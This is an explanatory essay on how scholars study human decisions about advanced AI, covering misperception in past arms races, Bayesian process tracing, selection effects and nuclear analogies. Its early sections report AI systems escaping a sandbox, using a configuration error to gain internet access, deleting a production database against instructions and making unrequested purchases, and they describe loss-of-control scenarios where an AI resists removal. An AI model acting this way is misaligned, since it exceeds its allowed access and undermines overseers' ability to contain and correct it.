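# How to Study Decisions About Advanced AI When Catastrophic Failures Have Few Precedents

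## What decisions are being studied, and why is evidence scarce?

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence at or beyond the current frontier, including systems that nobody has built yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match competent humans at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence would far exceed humans in nearly every cognitive field. People in governments and companies are already deciding how fast to build towards such systems, where to use them and how to respond to rivals who are also building them. Some of these decisions could be catastrophic or irreversible. Studying how people will make them involves political science, history and psychology as much as computing, because the subject is the human judgement of presidents, generals, chief executives and others who make decisions about AI. It does not include the choices that AI systems make when people delegate decisions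 to them.

Studying decisions about advanced AI makes sense only if people have a choice. The historian Alex Roland compared technology to an open door that people may or may not walk through, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) applies his metaphor to AI. On this view, forecasting what AI will be able to do is not enough to predict what people will do with it.

### Four kinds of decision

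Whether to continue or pause development is, for now, mostly up to company executives. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, paused training at least twice in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that it did so in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where the company kept it. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, after tightening security and barring internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Legislators could take this decision away from companies. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to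 VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Executives also decide whether to deploy a finished model, though more people have a say. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an advisory group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. The committee can delay a release until it is satisfied about safety, according to OpenAI's (2025) update for the Paris AI summit. They faced a hard case in September 2026 with the model Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model, when suitably equipped, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them, even in well-defended systems, without step-by-step human direction. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, and the company prepared to release it under stronger safeguards.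 Governments also deploy AI, and the gravest example would be a state letting a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

A head of state would decide, with the armed forces and intelligence services, whether to attack or sabotage a rival's AI project. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) consider cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and preventive war, which a state starts to stop a rival from becoming stronger later rather than to meet an imminent attack. They discuss these only as possibilities and have doubts about them. The two leading AI states, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless. But they think a government might risk war if it could see that a rival's systems were improving themselves at explosive speed.

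Heads of state also decide whether to join an agreement. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the two countries agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting due by November. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to the American account, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. The dialogue's name can mislead because Trump and his officials call AI in general "superintelligence", as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) points out.

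These decisions depend on one another, partly through what each side believes about the other. Many Americans believe their country is in a race with China to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find little sign of such a race in China's public conduct, but they warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold. A company's lobbying could in this way contribute to a misperception (a decision-maker's false belief about a rival, a technology or a situation) that later affects a decision about war.

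### Why the evidence is thin

Many writers on AI most fear a loss of control, in which people can no longer stop, correct or contain an AI system's consequential actions. The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works and found 40 such scenarios. Only 12 were described in enough detail to estimate their economic cost, and nothing that had happened when the paper was written matched any of those 12 in scale. Scholars studying how governments respond to a large loss of control therefore have only hypothetical scenarios to work with.

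A second difficulty is that a catastrophe might leave nobody to study it. Four of the 12 detailed scenarios end in human extinction. Researchers can therefore study only past decisions that humanity survived, however narrowly.

The technology and the rules that companies make for it also change faster than research does. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out the safeguards its models need in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, of September 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic put four versions into effect between February and May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). One was a comprehensive rewrite, and another made clear that the company remains free to pause even where the policy does not require it. If a political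 scientist had interviewed Anthropic's staff in 2025 about how the policy shaped their choices, the resulting article would have described rules that no longer applied by the time a journal printed it. OpenAI was also rewriting its framework in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

Secrecy also makes evidence scarce. VOA noted that no written statement released after the talks mentions the understanding Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen. Outsiders know of it because Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, described it to CNBC. China's state news agency quoted Xi as wanting AI to remain under human control, which is broader and vaguer than a rule about military decisions. We can't tell from this record whether the two men believe they agreed to the same thing. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to promote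 secrecy, in which case the record would get worse as the stakes rose.

### Which failures have precedents

How much precedent exists depends on how loss of control is defined. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes it as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which, read literally, covers events that have already happened. The *International AI Safety Report* requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", and probably no event has met that definition.

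Stix and colleagues deal with this by separating three degrees. They classify events by severity (how many people are harmed and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and they use economic cost as a stand-in for both.

A *deviation* does some harm but is easy to contain, and there are well-documented precedents. A coding system wiped a company's production database despite instructions to change nothing. OpenAI's agent Operator bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Stix and colleagues do not count such events as loss of control in the proper sense. They draw the line at a cost of about $1.4 billion, a figure they take from a 2011 US government risk assessment and adjust for inflation. The least costly scenario they plot would cost about $30 billion, about twenty times as much.

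*Bounded loss of control* does great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can contain it, though doing so may require great sacrifice. Eight of the 12 detailed scenarios fall into this category, and they have only partial precedents. Historians can study how officials responded to pandemics, blackouts, wars and cyberattacks that had other causes, but not how officials respond when the cause is a loss of control over AI. In one scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal after people take the systems offline, while hospitals and ports slow drastically. The AI incidents of 2026, which happened after this survey, may provide closer precedents on a smaller scale.

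*Strict loss of control* is maximally severe and permanent, as human extinction would be. The remaining four scenarios fall into this category and have no precedent.

Because costs for persistence were hard to find, Stix and colleagues used the same estimate for both measures. Their graph therefore cannot show an event that is terrible but brief, or mild but permanent. It sorts events by size and shows little about whether they can be reversed. Stix and colleagues also concede that control might be lost gradually, with no identifiable moment of loss. If so, it is harder to be sure that control has not already been lost.

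Loss of control is only one of the dangers. A state can also lose an AI race to a rival, or the race can start a war. Rendall and colleagues treat these two dangers as new versions of concerns familiar from past arms races, and regard the loss of control to something more intelligent than its makers as the new risk.

### Rare, irreversible and unprecedented events

People often use these words together for AI catastrophes. They name different properties, and each one disables a different way of learning.

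A rare event has happened, but too few times for us to estimate its probability reliably by counting. Suppose a company has released thirty models and one did serious harm. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from below 0.1 per cent to about 17 per cent, which is too wide to guide a decision. Even that calculation assumes that every release carries the same risk, which is plainly false if each model is more capable than the last.

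Irreversible events rule out trial and error, but they can still be common enough to study. Insurers can price death with confidence, for example, because people die separately and in large numbers. Such evidence is unavailable when a single event affects everyone. Strict loss of control could begin in one country and reach all of them, as Stix and colleagues stress, leaving no unaffected country to learn from the mistake.

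An unprecedented event has no past cases to compare it with, but it may still be likely. The political scientist James Fearon has asked how anyone can constructively define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, nobody can currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues take him to be discounting the threat, and answer that a danger can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. That seems right, but it only removes a reason for confidence that the danger is small and doesn't provide an estimate of its probability. Rendall and colleagues also suggest that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which could make them careless about loss of control but also slower to start a preventive war.

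Some decisions that could lead to an unprecedented outcome have precedents. OpenAI has paused and resumed within weeks, so a pause is reversible and there are cases to examine. Companies frequently release models, and presidents have signed agreements about dangerous technologies. Evidence is scarcest for attacks and sabotage, such as a strike on a nuclear-armed rival's data centres.

### Predicting, explaining and advising

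Predicting a decision means saying beforehand what someone will do, such as whether OpenAI will pause again after the next escape. A reliable pattern is enough for that, even if nobody understands it. Explaining a decision means showing why someone made it. Explaining the September pause would require finding out who at OpenAI knew what, who argued for carrying on, and what settled the matter. The company's public account does not give that much detail. A correct explanation can still be of little use for prediction if the circumstances will not recur.

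Giving advice also requires judging what would follow from each option and which results are worth having. Rendall and colleagues say it seems very hard to predict how AGI and superintelligence will affect international relations, yet they urge the United States to put safety first and avoid provoking a race. These positions are consistent because their case rests largely on the size of the possible loss, but it also depends on the claim that racing makes the loss more likely. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued the reverse in 2024, saying that a healthy American lead would give the country room to slow down and get safety right. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes both that China would not go to war in the meantime and that Washington would care enough about safety to use the lead. Both objections involve predictions about what governments would decide, and the advice depends on such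 predictions.

### Three terms and a list of methods

A *reference class* is the set of past cases that someone considers similar enough to a new one to inform a judgement about it. The choice is rarely obvious. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws lessons from oil and tobacco companies that misrepresented critical data, but notes that AI companies don't necessarily share their motives. If the motives differ, the lesson must rest on another similarity, presumably that in each industry the companies knew more about the risk than the regulators did. A reference class can also be too small. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports Zaidi and Dafoe's warning that nuclear history, one source of lessons for AI, provides a sample of one.

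*External validity* is the degree to which a finding holds outside the setting of the original study. If students in a laboratory refuse to order a strike on a data centre, that does not show that a sleep-deprived president with advisers and rivals would also refuse.

A *selection effect* is a distortion that arises because some cases are more likely than others to be observed or studied. One may affect the count of 12 detailed scenarios. Extinction is unusually easy to put a price on, as Stix and colleagues admit, so extinction scenarios passed their test for detail more easily than others did. Evidence about company decisions has the same problem. The press reports pauses that happen, but a pause that executives discussed and rejected usually leaves no public trace. A researcher who wants to know why companies pause needs both kinds of case.

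Researchers study these decisions in several ways. Some reconstruct historical cases of misperception, or draw analogies from nuclear history and conventional conflict. Others build formal models of races and wars, run psychological experiments, or hold wargames, in which players make decisions in a simulated crisis and face the consequences. Some have language models play the decision-makers. Forecasters estimate the probabilities of future events or write scenarios, and investigators study AI incidents and what people decided after them.

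## What can a few historical cases of misperception show?

Historical case studies let researchers trace how a misperception formed and affected policy. With access to both governments' papers, a historian can compare what leaders believed about a rival with what the rival was doing. People who warn against an AI race often cite two such studies, in which American scientists and officials hurried to build a weapon before an enemy who was hardly trying to build one. How much a few cases can show depends on how the errors arose and why scholars chose those cases.

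### Jervis's account of misperception

Most work on the subject starts from Robert Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976; new edition 2017). *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis 1968) had already set out the book's central claim that decision-makers fit new information into the theories they hold, and so tend to see what they expect. Expectations matter most when the evidence is ambiguous, as evidence about a rival's intentions nearly always is, because accurate clues arrive mixed with noise and deliberate deception. Jervis supported the claim partly with laboratory experiments but mostly with diplomatic history.

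Jervis does not regard this habit as irrational. Nobody can interpret a fact without some theory, and a scientist who gave up a well-supported theory at every awkward observation would get nowhere. But people sometimes explain away the observation that matters. In 1795 the astronomer Lalande noticed that a star seemed to have moved, thought this unreasonable, and crossed out his first reading. Had he followed it up, he might have discovered Neptune. Jervis thinks that leaders and scholars hold on to their views too long more often than they drop them too quickly. Holding on is especially easy when contrary evidence arrives in small pieces, because they can dismiss each piece separately.

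Rivals also look more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than they are. A government sees another's finished policy and misses the bargaining, confusion and disobedience behind it. In the late 1880s, American and German agents in Samoa behaved provocatively while their governments were trying to settle a dispute over the islands. Each government tended to assume that the other's agents were following orders, and grew more suspicious. An American official who assumed that the Chinese government was behind every release by a Chinese AI company could be making the same mistake.

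Jervis's third claim is that leaders draw too much from vivid past events, especially those that were recent, had large consequences for their country, or involved them personally. Anthony Eden left the British government in the 1930s because of his views on foreign policy, and events proved him right. Jervis thinks this probably made him readier to see another Hitler in Egypt's President Nasser. Hitler's career made officials quicker to think the next rival was an aggressor, even though it did not make this any more likely. The lessons people take from such events are often crude. E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations* objects that the lesson of the 1930s has shrunk to a choice between appeasement and resistance, as if no government could combine them. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *How to Learn Lessons from History* (2001) describes the sample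 behind people's lessons as very small, made up of their formative adult experience and the latest event that looks similar.

One comparison in Jervis's book comes close to isolating this effect. After the landings at Gallipoli failed in 1915, the British concluded that amphibious operations were unlikely to succeed. The Americans, who had not fought there, saw that new doctrine and technology might solve the problem. They developed the tactics they later used against Japan, according to a review of the book on The Cove, an Australian Army website.

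### The fear of a German atomic bomb

In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl retell both mistaken races. The order of events matters in each, because a belief that is reasonable one year can be careless two years later.

The fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable at first. German scientists had been the first to split the nucleus of a heavy element. In August 1939, a month before Germany invaded Poland, Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt to urge American work on an atomic weapon. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941. German physicists were studying the problem by then, but their government had not decided how far to take the work, so the Americans could not yet have misjudged its decision.

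In June 1942 Germany decided against a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. Albert Speer, who ran armaments production, and the physicists thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and other weapons needed the materials and labour. The Allies did not know this. They went on believing that Germany was racing to build a bomb, and the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build one, expanded because of that belief. By 1944 it was taking 0.4 per cent of US gross domestic product. Late that year the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned from a British colleague that there was no German programme to deter, and he resigned. No other scientist left for that reason. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

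The dates complicate the usual moral of this case. Until mid-1942, the fear of a German bomb was a guess about an open question. For roughly two years after that, it was an error, but wartime secrecy is enough to explain it. From late 1944, at least some people on the project could have known that the fear was mistaken, yet the work continued, so something else must have been sustaining it by then. Possible explanations include the war with Japan and the effort already put into the project.

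### The missile gap

The second race began with real Soviet achievements. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American ICBM tests failed that year. In November the Gaither Report, by a panel advising President Eisenhower, warned of a Soviet lead in missiles. By the summer of 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred ICBMs, perhaps as early as 1959 and almost certainly by 1961. A force of that size could have destroyed most American bombers before they took off.

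The Soviets did not build such a force. They decided against a large build-up in 1958, while Nikita Khrushchev, their leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Some in the US Army and Navy doubted the Air Force's figures, but their doubts had no effect. In 1961 American intelligence produced a new estimate. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the problem at the research organisation RAND, recalled that it put the Soviet force at four ICBMs, all at one site, when the United States had about forty. In October a senior Pentagon official gave a speech that let the Soviets know Washington had discovered how small their force was, but the American build-up continued.

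Jervis's theory fits this case better than the German one. Ellsberg wrote that the figure of four missiles virtually demolished the premise that the Soviets were pursuing world conquest as Hitler had. The analysts had assumed the Soviets had this goal and worked out how many missiles they would want to achieve it. But psychology explains only part of the error, because Khrushchev was also lying, and the Air Force stood to gain missiles of its own if Congress believed him.

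### Two threats that officials underestimated

American intelligence made the opposite mistake about the first Soviet atomic bomb, which the Soviet Union tested in August 1949, years before the CIA expected. Drawing on Donald Steury's work, Jervis (2006) suggests in *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* that the CIA may have missed signs of large-scale enrichment because it was so sure that the Soviets were short of uranium. If so, expectations distorted the estimate here too, this time by making the CIA underestimate Soviet progress. We therefore cannot use the theory to predict which way officials will err unless we already know what they expect.

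Western governments also underestimated Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, international inspectors found a nuclear programme so advanced that Iraq could have made its first weapon by 1993 if the war had not interrupted it. British intelligence had estimated a date two years later, according to the Iraq Inquiry, the official British investigation of the 2003 war. The surprise influenced later British intelligence assessments, which tended to look at what Iraq might be able to do in the worst case.

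UN inspectors withdrew from Iraq in December 1998 after harassment and Iraqi refusal to cooperate, according to the National Security Archive. In October 2002 US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme and could assemble a device by the end of the decade, according to the *Case Study* on Iraq by the commission that President Bush later appointed to investigate the intelligence failure. After the invasion of 2003, American search teams found no significant programme, but they found signs that Saddam Hussein wanted to keep the option open, according to AFIO (2014), an association of former intelligence officers. The commission concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements, as Time's *The intelligence community was dead wrong* reported.

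The earlier surprise probably contributed to the later error. Jervis had described this pattern in 1968, reversing the philosopher George Santayana's maxim about forgetting history: "Those who remember the past are condemned to make the opposite mistakes." Because the underestimate of Iraq probably made the later overestimate more likely, the two cases are not independent, and counting one of each does not show that errors balance out.

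### Tracing the cause of one error

Scholars disagree about why the agencies misjudged Iraq's weapons programs in 2002. Jervis mainly blames the analysts' reasoning. He argues that they did not test alternative hypotheses, ignored negative evidence (the absence of things they should have found if Iraq had the weapons), and interpreted the remaining evidence to fit what they believed. Rovner (2012) blames policymakers, arguing that their pressure before the war led the agencies to misuse worst-case scenarios.

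Researchers can choose between such accounts by process tracing, which means testing a causal explanation of one case against evidence about the steps between cause and outcome. They write down what events each explanation implies, and in what order, then check the record for them.

If expectations caused the mistake, analysts in other countries, whom the White House could not pressure, should have made it too. Most did, and Jervis knows of only a few scattered dissenters, reportedly including the French president, Jacques Chirac. But Chirac also remarked that intelligence services "intoxicate each other". If the services were sharing the same reports, their agreement is closer to one observation than to several.

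If pressure mattered, the estimates should have hardened more than new evidence justified as the campaign for war gathered strength. There is support for this too. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the agencies agreed in early 2002 that war and inspections had destroyed most of Iraq's prohibited weapons, and they had no reliable information on whether it was making chemical ones. By October they were much more confident. But some of the hardening may have had another cause. While the analysts were drafting the October estimate, a very well-placed source sent reports that seemed to confirm it. According to Jervis, the analysts never saw these reports, but the reports made the people in charge more confident.

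The order of events can also rule out a cause. *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, a post on Duck of Minerva, a blog by international relations scholars, reports that the public campaign for the war began before the October estimate was written, and that neither Bush nor his national security adviser read all of it at the time. So the estimate cannot have started the campaign, although earlier beliefs about Iraqi weapons could have.

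Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how far one such finding should move a researcher. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.5 to the explanation that political pressure hardened the estimates. She then learns that the estimates did harden during 2002. She thinks this had a 0.6 chance of happening if the explanation is true and a 0.2 chance if it is false. (The numbers are invented.) Her new probability is

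(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75.

Her probability rises because of the ratio of 0.6 to 0.2. Evidence that was equally likely either way would have left it at 0.5, however dramatic it was. If she had found that the estimates did not harden, she should have lowered her probability to 0.33, and a researcher can justify raising it in this case only if she would have lowered it in that one. A second finding of equal strength would raise it to 0.9 if the finding were independent, but she should stay near 0.75 if it comes from the same witness telling the same story.

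A colleague who started at 0.1 would reach only 0.25 on the same evidence. Both have reasoned correctly, and they still disagree. This is also why Jervis hesitates to call leaders irrational when they read ambiguous evidence in line with their beliefs. An official with strong, well-founded prior beliefs should not change his mind over one report.

The 0.2 is the hardest number to defend in this calculation. It depends on how often intelligence estimates become firmer before a war when nobody is pressuring the analysts, and no amount of detail about Iraq can show that.

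### Comparing the cases

Structured comparison means asking the same questions about every case, so that the researcher does not just report whatever is most striking in each. *Misperception and the Causes of War* (Levy, 1983) separates misperceptions of capabilities from misperceptions of intentions, so one useful question is which kind each case involved. The table adds other questions.

| Case | What officials believed | What was true | Error about | Likely sources of the error |
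|---|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb, 1942–44 | Germany was racing to build one | Germany had decided against a crash programme | Intentions | Early German lead in physics; wartime secrecy |
| Missile gap, 1957–61 | The Soviets would soon have hundreds of ICBMs | They had four in 1961, by Ellsberg's account | Both | Assumed Soviet aims; Khrushchev's boasts; Air Force interests |
| Soviet bomb, 1949 | A test was still years away | The Soviets tested in August 1949 | Capabilities | Belief in a uranium shortage |
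| Iraq before 1991 | A weapon was possible by about 1995 | A weapon was possible by 1993 | Capabilities | Iraqi secrecy |
| Iraq, 2002–03 | Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme | It had no significant programme | Both | Surprise of 1991; untested assumptions; perhaps political pressure |

All five cases involved secrecy, and most involved strong expectations, but the table can't show that these factors cause misperception. It includes no officials who faced equal secrecy, held equally strong expectations and turned out to be right. If such cases are common, neither factor explains much. The Gallipoli comparison is stronger evidence about causes than the table, because the British and the Americans considered the same failure and reached different conclusions.

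Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, says that the obvious way to test whether misperception causes war would be to compare accurate perceptions with inaccurate ones. The cases needed for this comparison are missing partly because historians and political scientists are drawn to conflict, and know little about how well friendly governments understand each other. Jervis suspects that good relations owe more to routine and constraint than to accurate perception. If he is right, misperception may be nearly as common in peace as before wars, and finding it before a war would tell us little about what caused the war.

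### Why famous errors mislead

A calculation shows how large this selection effect can be. Suppose a government had to judge a rival's weapons programme on 100 occasions and misperceived the rival on 20 of them. Because errors make good books, scholars study 16 of the 20 errors (80 per cent) but only 8 of the 80 correct judgements (10 per cent). Misperception then appears in 16 of the 24 cases studied, or 67 per cent, when the true figure is 20 per cent.

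In the example, the true odds are one misperception to four accurate judgements. Scholars are eight times as likely to study a given misperception as a given accurate judgement, so the odds among the cases they study are two to one. Anyone who knew this factor of eight could calculate the true odds from the studied cases, but in practice nobody knows it, because nobody has a list of the occasions on which a government assessed a rival correctly and nothing memorable followed.

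Adding more mistaken races to the list does not make it more representative if people found them by searching for mistaken races. More examples are easy to find. American estimates in the mid-1950s put the number of Soviet long-range bombers in the hundreds when there were about thirty, and the Soviet Union built a vast biological weapons programme partly because it assumed the United States would cheat on the treaty banning them. Each addition makes the pattern look more solid, but Belfield and Ruhl are careful to say that not all sprints for new weapons are mistaken.

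Jervis's own claim that states overestimate each other's hostility more often than they underestimate it is vulnerable to this problem. In 1968 he based it on the impression that there "seem to be more cases" of needless alarm than of false security. He gives no count, and it isn't obvious which kind of case is overrepresented, since a surprise attack is at least as memorable as an unnecessary arms race. His reasons for expecting the tendency are better evidence. Some officials think it is their job to be suspicious, and leaders who mean no harm find it hard to believe that anyone fears them. In 1950 the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, saw no danger in sending troops towards the Chinese border in Korea because he thought China understood that the United States was not a threat. China intervened, and American leaders took this as proof of unremitting hostility. The episode shows how an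 overestimate can arise, but it isn't evidence of how often that happens.

### Beliefs that were false but reasonable

A serious objection to studying these cases is that many of the people in them were not at fault. A belief can be false and still be the best reading of the evidence at the time. Jervis distinguishes judging a perception by its outcome from judging it by the reasoning behind it, and the two standards often lead to different conclusions. Robert Vansittart of the British Foreign Office saw early on that Hitler meant to overturn the European order. He was right, but it is not clear that he had more evidence or reasoned better than the officials who disagreed with him. He attributed his view to knowing the Germans better.

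Probabilistic beliefs make the problem worse. If an adviser in 1942 had put the chance of a German bomb at 30 per cent, the absence of one would not prove him wrong, just as a dry day does not refute a forecast of a 30 per cent chance of rain. We can check a weather forecaster's probabilities against hundreds of days, but we can check the adviser's estimate against only one outcome.

It can be right to act on a belief that is probably false. Jervis notes that leaders must consider how bad each error would be as well as how likely it is. Suppose that being unprepared for a real German bomb would have been ten times as bad as building an American one needlessly. Preparing would then make sense if the chance of a German bomb exceeded one in eleven. Belfield and Ruhl accept similar reasoning, and say that American scientists were surely right to press for the bomb in 1942, given how little they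 knew.

The answer depends on how bad each mistake is assumed to be, though, and people who favour a build-up tend to underestimate the harm of a needless one. Richard Perle, later a US assistant secretary of defence, said that if the Soviets turned out not to be aggressive, the only consequence of extra American arms would be wasted money. This ignores how the other side will react and what harm the weapons themselves may do. Belfield and Ruhl argue that the missile race hastened the present situation, in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. If a needless race is as bad as being unprepared for a real one, the threshold rises from 9 to 50 per cent.

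The misjudgement of Iraq is harder to excuse. The Carnegie Endowment judged that the nuclear threat was "largely knowable at the time", because inspectors had dismantled the programme after 1991 and nuclear facilities are large, expensive, dependent on imports and difficult to hide. That judgement may be partly hindsight, since the same kind of facility had escaped notice before 1991. But a historian can find some mistakes in documents written before the outcome was known. Jervis gives an example from Iran in 1978, when American analysts believed that the Shah would crack down if the unrest became serious. When he did not, they took this as evidence that he was in control, so only his fall could have shown them they were wrong.

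It would therefore be fairer to set aside everything dated after the decision and ask whether the officials had considered alternatives and could have said what would change their minds. Jervis recommended in 1968 that leaders write down in advance what evidence would count against their theories. Where leaders have done so, historians can judge them by the criteria they recorded.

Official inquiries rarely work this way. Jervis finds that political bias and excessive hindsight marred the British and American inquiries on Iraq. He is not a neutral observer either, since he led a small team that studied the failure's lessons and the CIA reviewed his article before publication, though he says it deleted nothing. AFIO points out that the White House allowed the American commission to examine the intelligence agencies but not policymakers' decisions. Evidence for Rovner's explanation would be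 mostly in the areas the commission could not examine, so its absence from the commission's findings is only weak evidence against that explanation.

### Whether the errors changed what happened

A false belief that preceded a bad decision may not have caused it, so researchers have to ask what leaders would have done had they known the truth. Jervis thinks a better understanding of Hitler would have led Britain and France to fight earlier but would not have prevented the war. He is less sure about 1914. The misjudgements of July probably made little difference, but the governments might well have held back if they had known that they faced four years of slaughter. He stresses that such questions have no conclusive answers.

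Belfield and Ruhl argue that better intelligence in 1942 could have delayed nuclear weapons, partly because the Soviets would have had no Manhattan Project to steal from. Whether a delay would have given international control a better chance than it had under the failed Baruch Plan of 1946 is even more speculative. In both cases the truth eventually came out, which gives some evidence on the narrower question of whether it would have stopped the race. One scientist resigned when word spread in 1944 that there was no German programme, and the build-up continued after the missile gap was found in 1961 not to exist. Earlier knowledge might still have helped, since it is easier not to begin a programme than to stop one that has contracts, staff and supporters in Congress. But the cases are evidence against the idea that correcting a misperception is enough to end a race once it has started.

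Belfield and Ruhl extend the warning to AI. They cite Missy Cummings, an AI expert, who argues that AI advances are relatively easy to fake, and that other countries may then spend heavily trying to match abilities that nobody has. Khrushchev's boasts make this credible, since he misled American analysts about missiles, which are much easier to count than the abilities of software. The historical cases give good reason to think that a government could race against a rival who is not racing, that the rival might encourage the mistake, and that the race might continue after the mistake is corrected.

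These cases cannot show how likely it is that a particular claim of a race is false. If a US official hears in 2026 that China is sprinting towards superintelligence, the false claims about Germany and Soviet missiles are reasons to doubt it, but the Soviet bomb and Iraq before 1991 are precedents for believing it. To decide which precedents apply, the official needs evidence about China's spending, computing power and research. All five cases also concern what a rival had or wanted. Officials deciding about advanced AI may also be wrong about whether they can control their own system, and none of these cases shows how people handle that error.

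## When do lessons from nuclear history apply to AI?

An official who asks whether China's AI programme resembles the German bomb project of 1942 or the Soviet one of 1949 is reasoning by analogy. Writers on AI turn to nuclear history especially often, both to judge a rival's progress and to argue that AI needs an international agency, that rival states will refuse to join one, or that governments will do nothing until a disaster frightens them. Critics usually answer, correctly, that AI is not much like a bomb, but that doesn't settle whether a particular lesson applies.

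### How an analogy supports an inference

An argument from analogy compares a source case, which we know something about, with a target case, which we want to know about. Because the two are alike in some respects, we infer that the target may also share a further feature of the source. Counting similarities and differences is not a sound way to judge such an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) shows why with an example. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which makes it somewhat plausible that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, which made it less like Antarctica than it is today but a better candidate for life, because cold hinders life.

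The philosopher Mary Hesse therefore required the known similarities and the further feature to be causally related in the source case. Paul Bartha later still required a connection but allowed other kinds, such as a strong correlation. A difference between the cases counts against the argument only if the connection depends on what differs.

Courts reason this way. In 1932 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held a manufacturer liable after a customer fell ill from a snail in a bottle of ginger beer, because the maker could have foreseen the harm and the customer had no chance to examine the contents. Courts later applied the principle to engineers whose careless repair made a lift collapse, although lifts and ginger beer have almost nothing else in common. They refused to apply it to a workman hurt by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew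 about its defects.

A lesson from history can be wrong because the historian is mistaken about what caused the outcome, or because that cause is missing from the new case. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a historian gives a probability of 0.6 to her explanation of why a treaty failed, and 0.5 to the claim that AI meets the conditions that explanation requires. The chance that an AI treaty would fail for that reason is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. It could still fail for other reasons, which the analogy doesn't cover.

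Some analogies are meant only to show that an idea is worth testing. Darwin thought that the analogy with animal breeding made natural selection probable only in "some very slight degree", which was enough to justify testing it. Nuclear history can easily show that an idea about AI is worth testing, but using it to forecast what a government will do is much harder.

### How leaders use analogies

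Leaders reason from analogies whether or not the analogies are sound, so even a bad one can help predict a decision. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied this in *Analogies at War* (1992), mainly through the American decisions of 1965 to fight in Vietnam. He argues that leaders use an analogy to work out what kind of problem they face, how much is at stake and what response it calls for. They also use it to judge how likely each option is to work, whether it is morally right and what dangers it carries. President Johnson's advisers used the Korean War in this way. They saw another communist north attacking a non-communist south, expected that American troops could stop it, and worried that too violent a campaign would bring China in.

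The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis* takes the more suspicious view that people who use historical analogies are typically motivated reasoners already. Khong's best evidence against this is how Johnson intervened in Vietnam. A wish to fight would explain why he went to war, but not why he chose gradual bombing over the heavier attacks some of his generals wanted. Fear that China would enter the war, as it had in Korea, explains both the intervention and its limits.

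Like Jervis, Khong found that leaders often choose their analogies badly, taking one that comes easily to mind and looks similar on the surface. George Ball, a senior State Department official, argued that the Vietnam War was more like France's defeat there in 1954 than like the Korean War, but persuaded almost nobody. Mouritzen (2025), in *Don't mention the war*, adds that leaders making geopolitical decisions typically refer to their own country's last major war. If he is right, American and Chinese leaders may approach the same AI crisis with different wars in mind.

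AI executives use analogies too. Röhrlich notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate in 2023 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was a precedent for regulating technology. People are likely to see a problem of inspection if they think of the IAEA and a race if they think of the Manhattan Project. But we can't tell from a public statement whether the analogy shaped the speaker's view or came afterwards. Khong could study the Johnson administration's internal papers for such evidence, whereas outsiders have no comparable record for AI companies.

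### What scholars have taken from nuclear history

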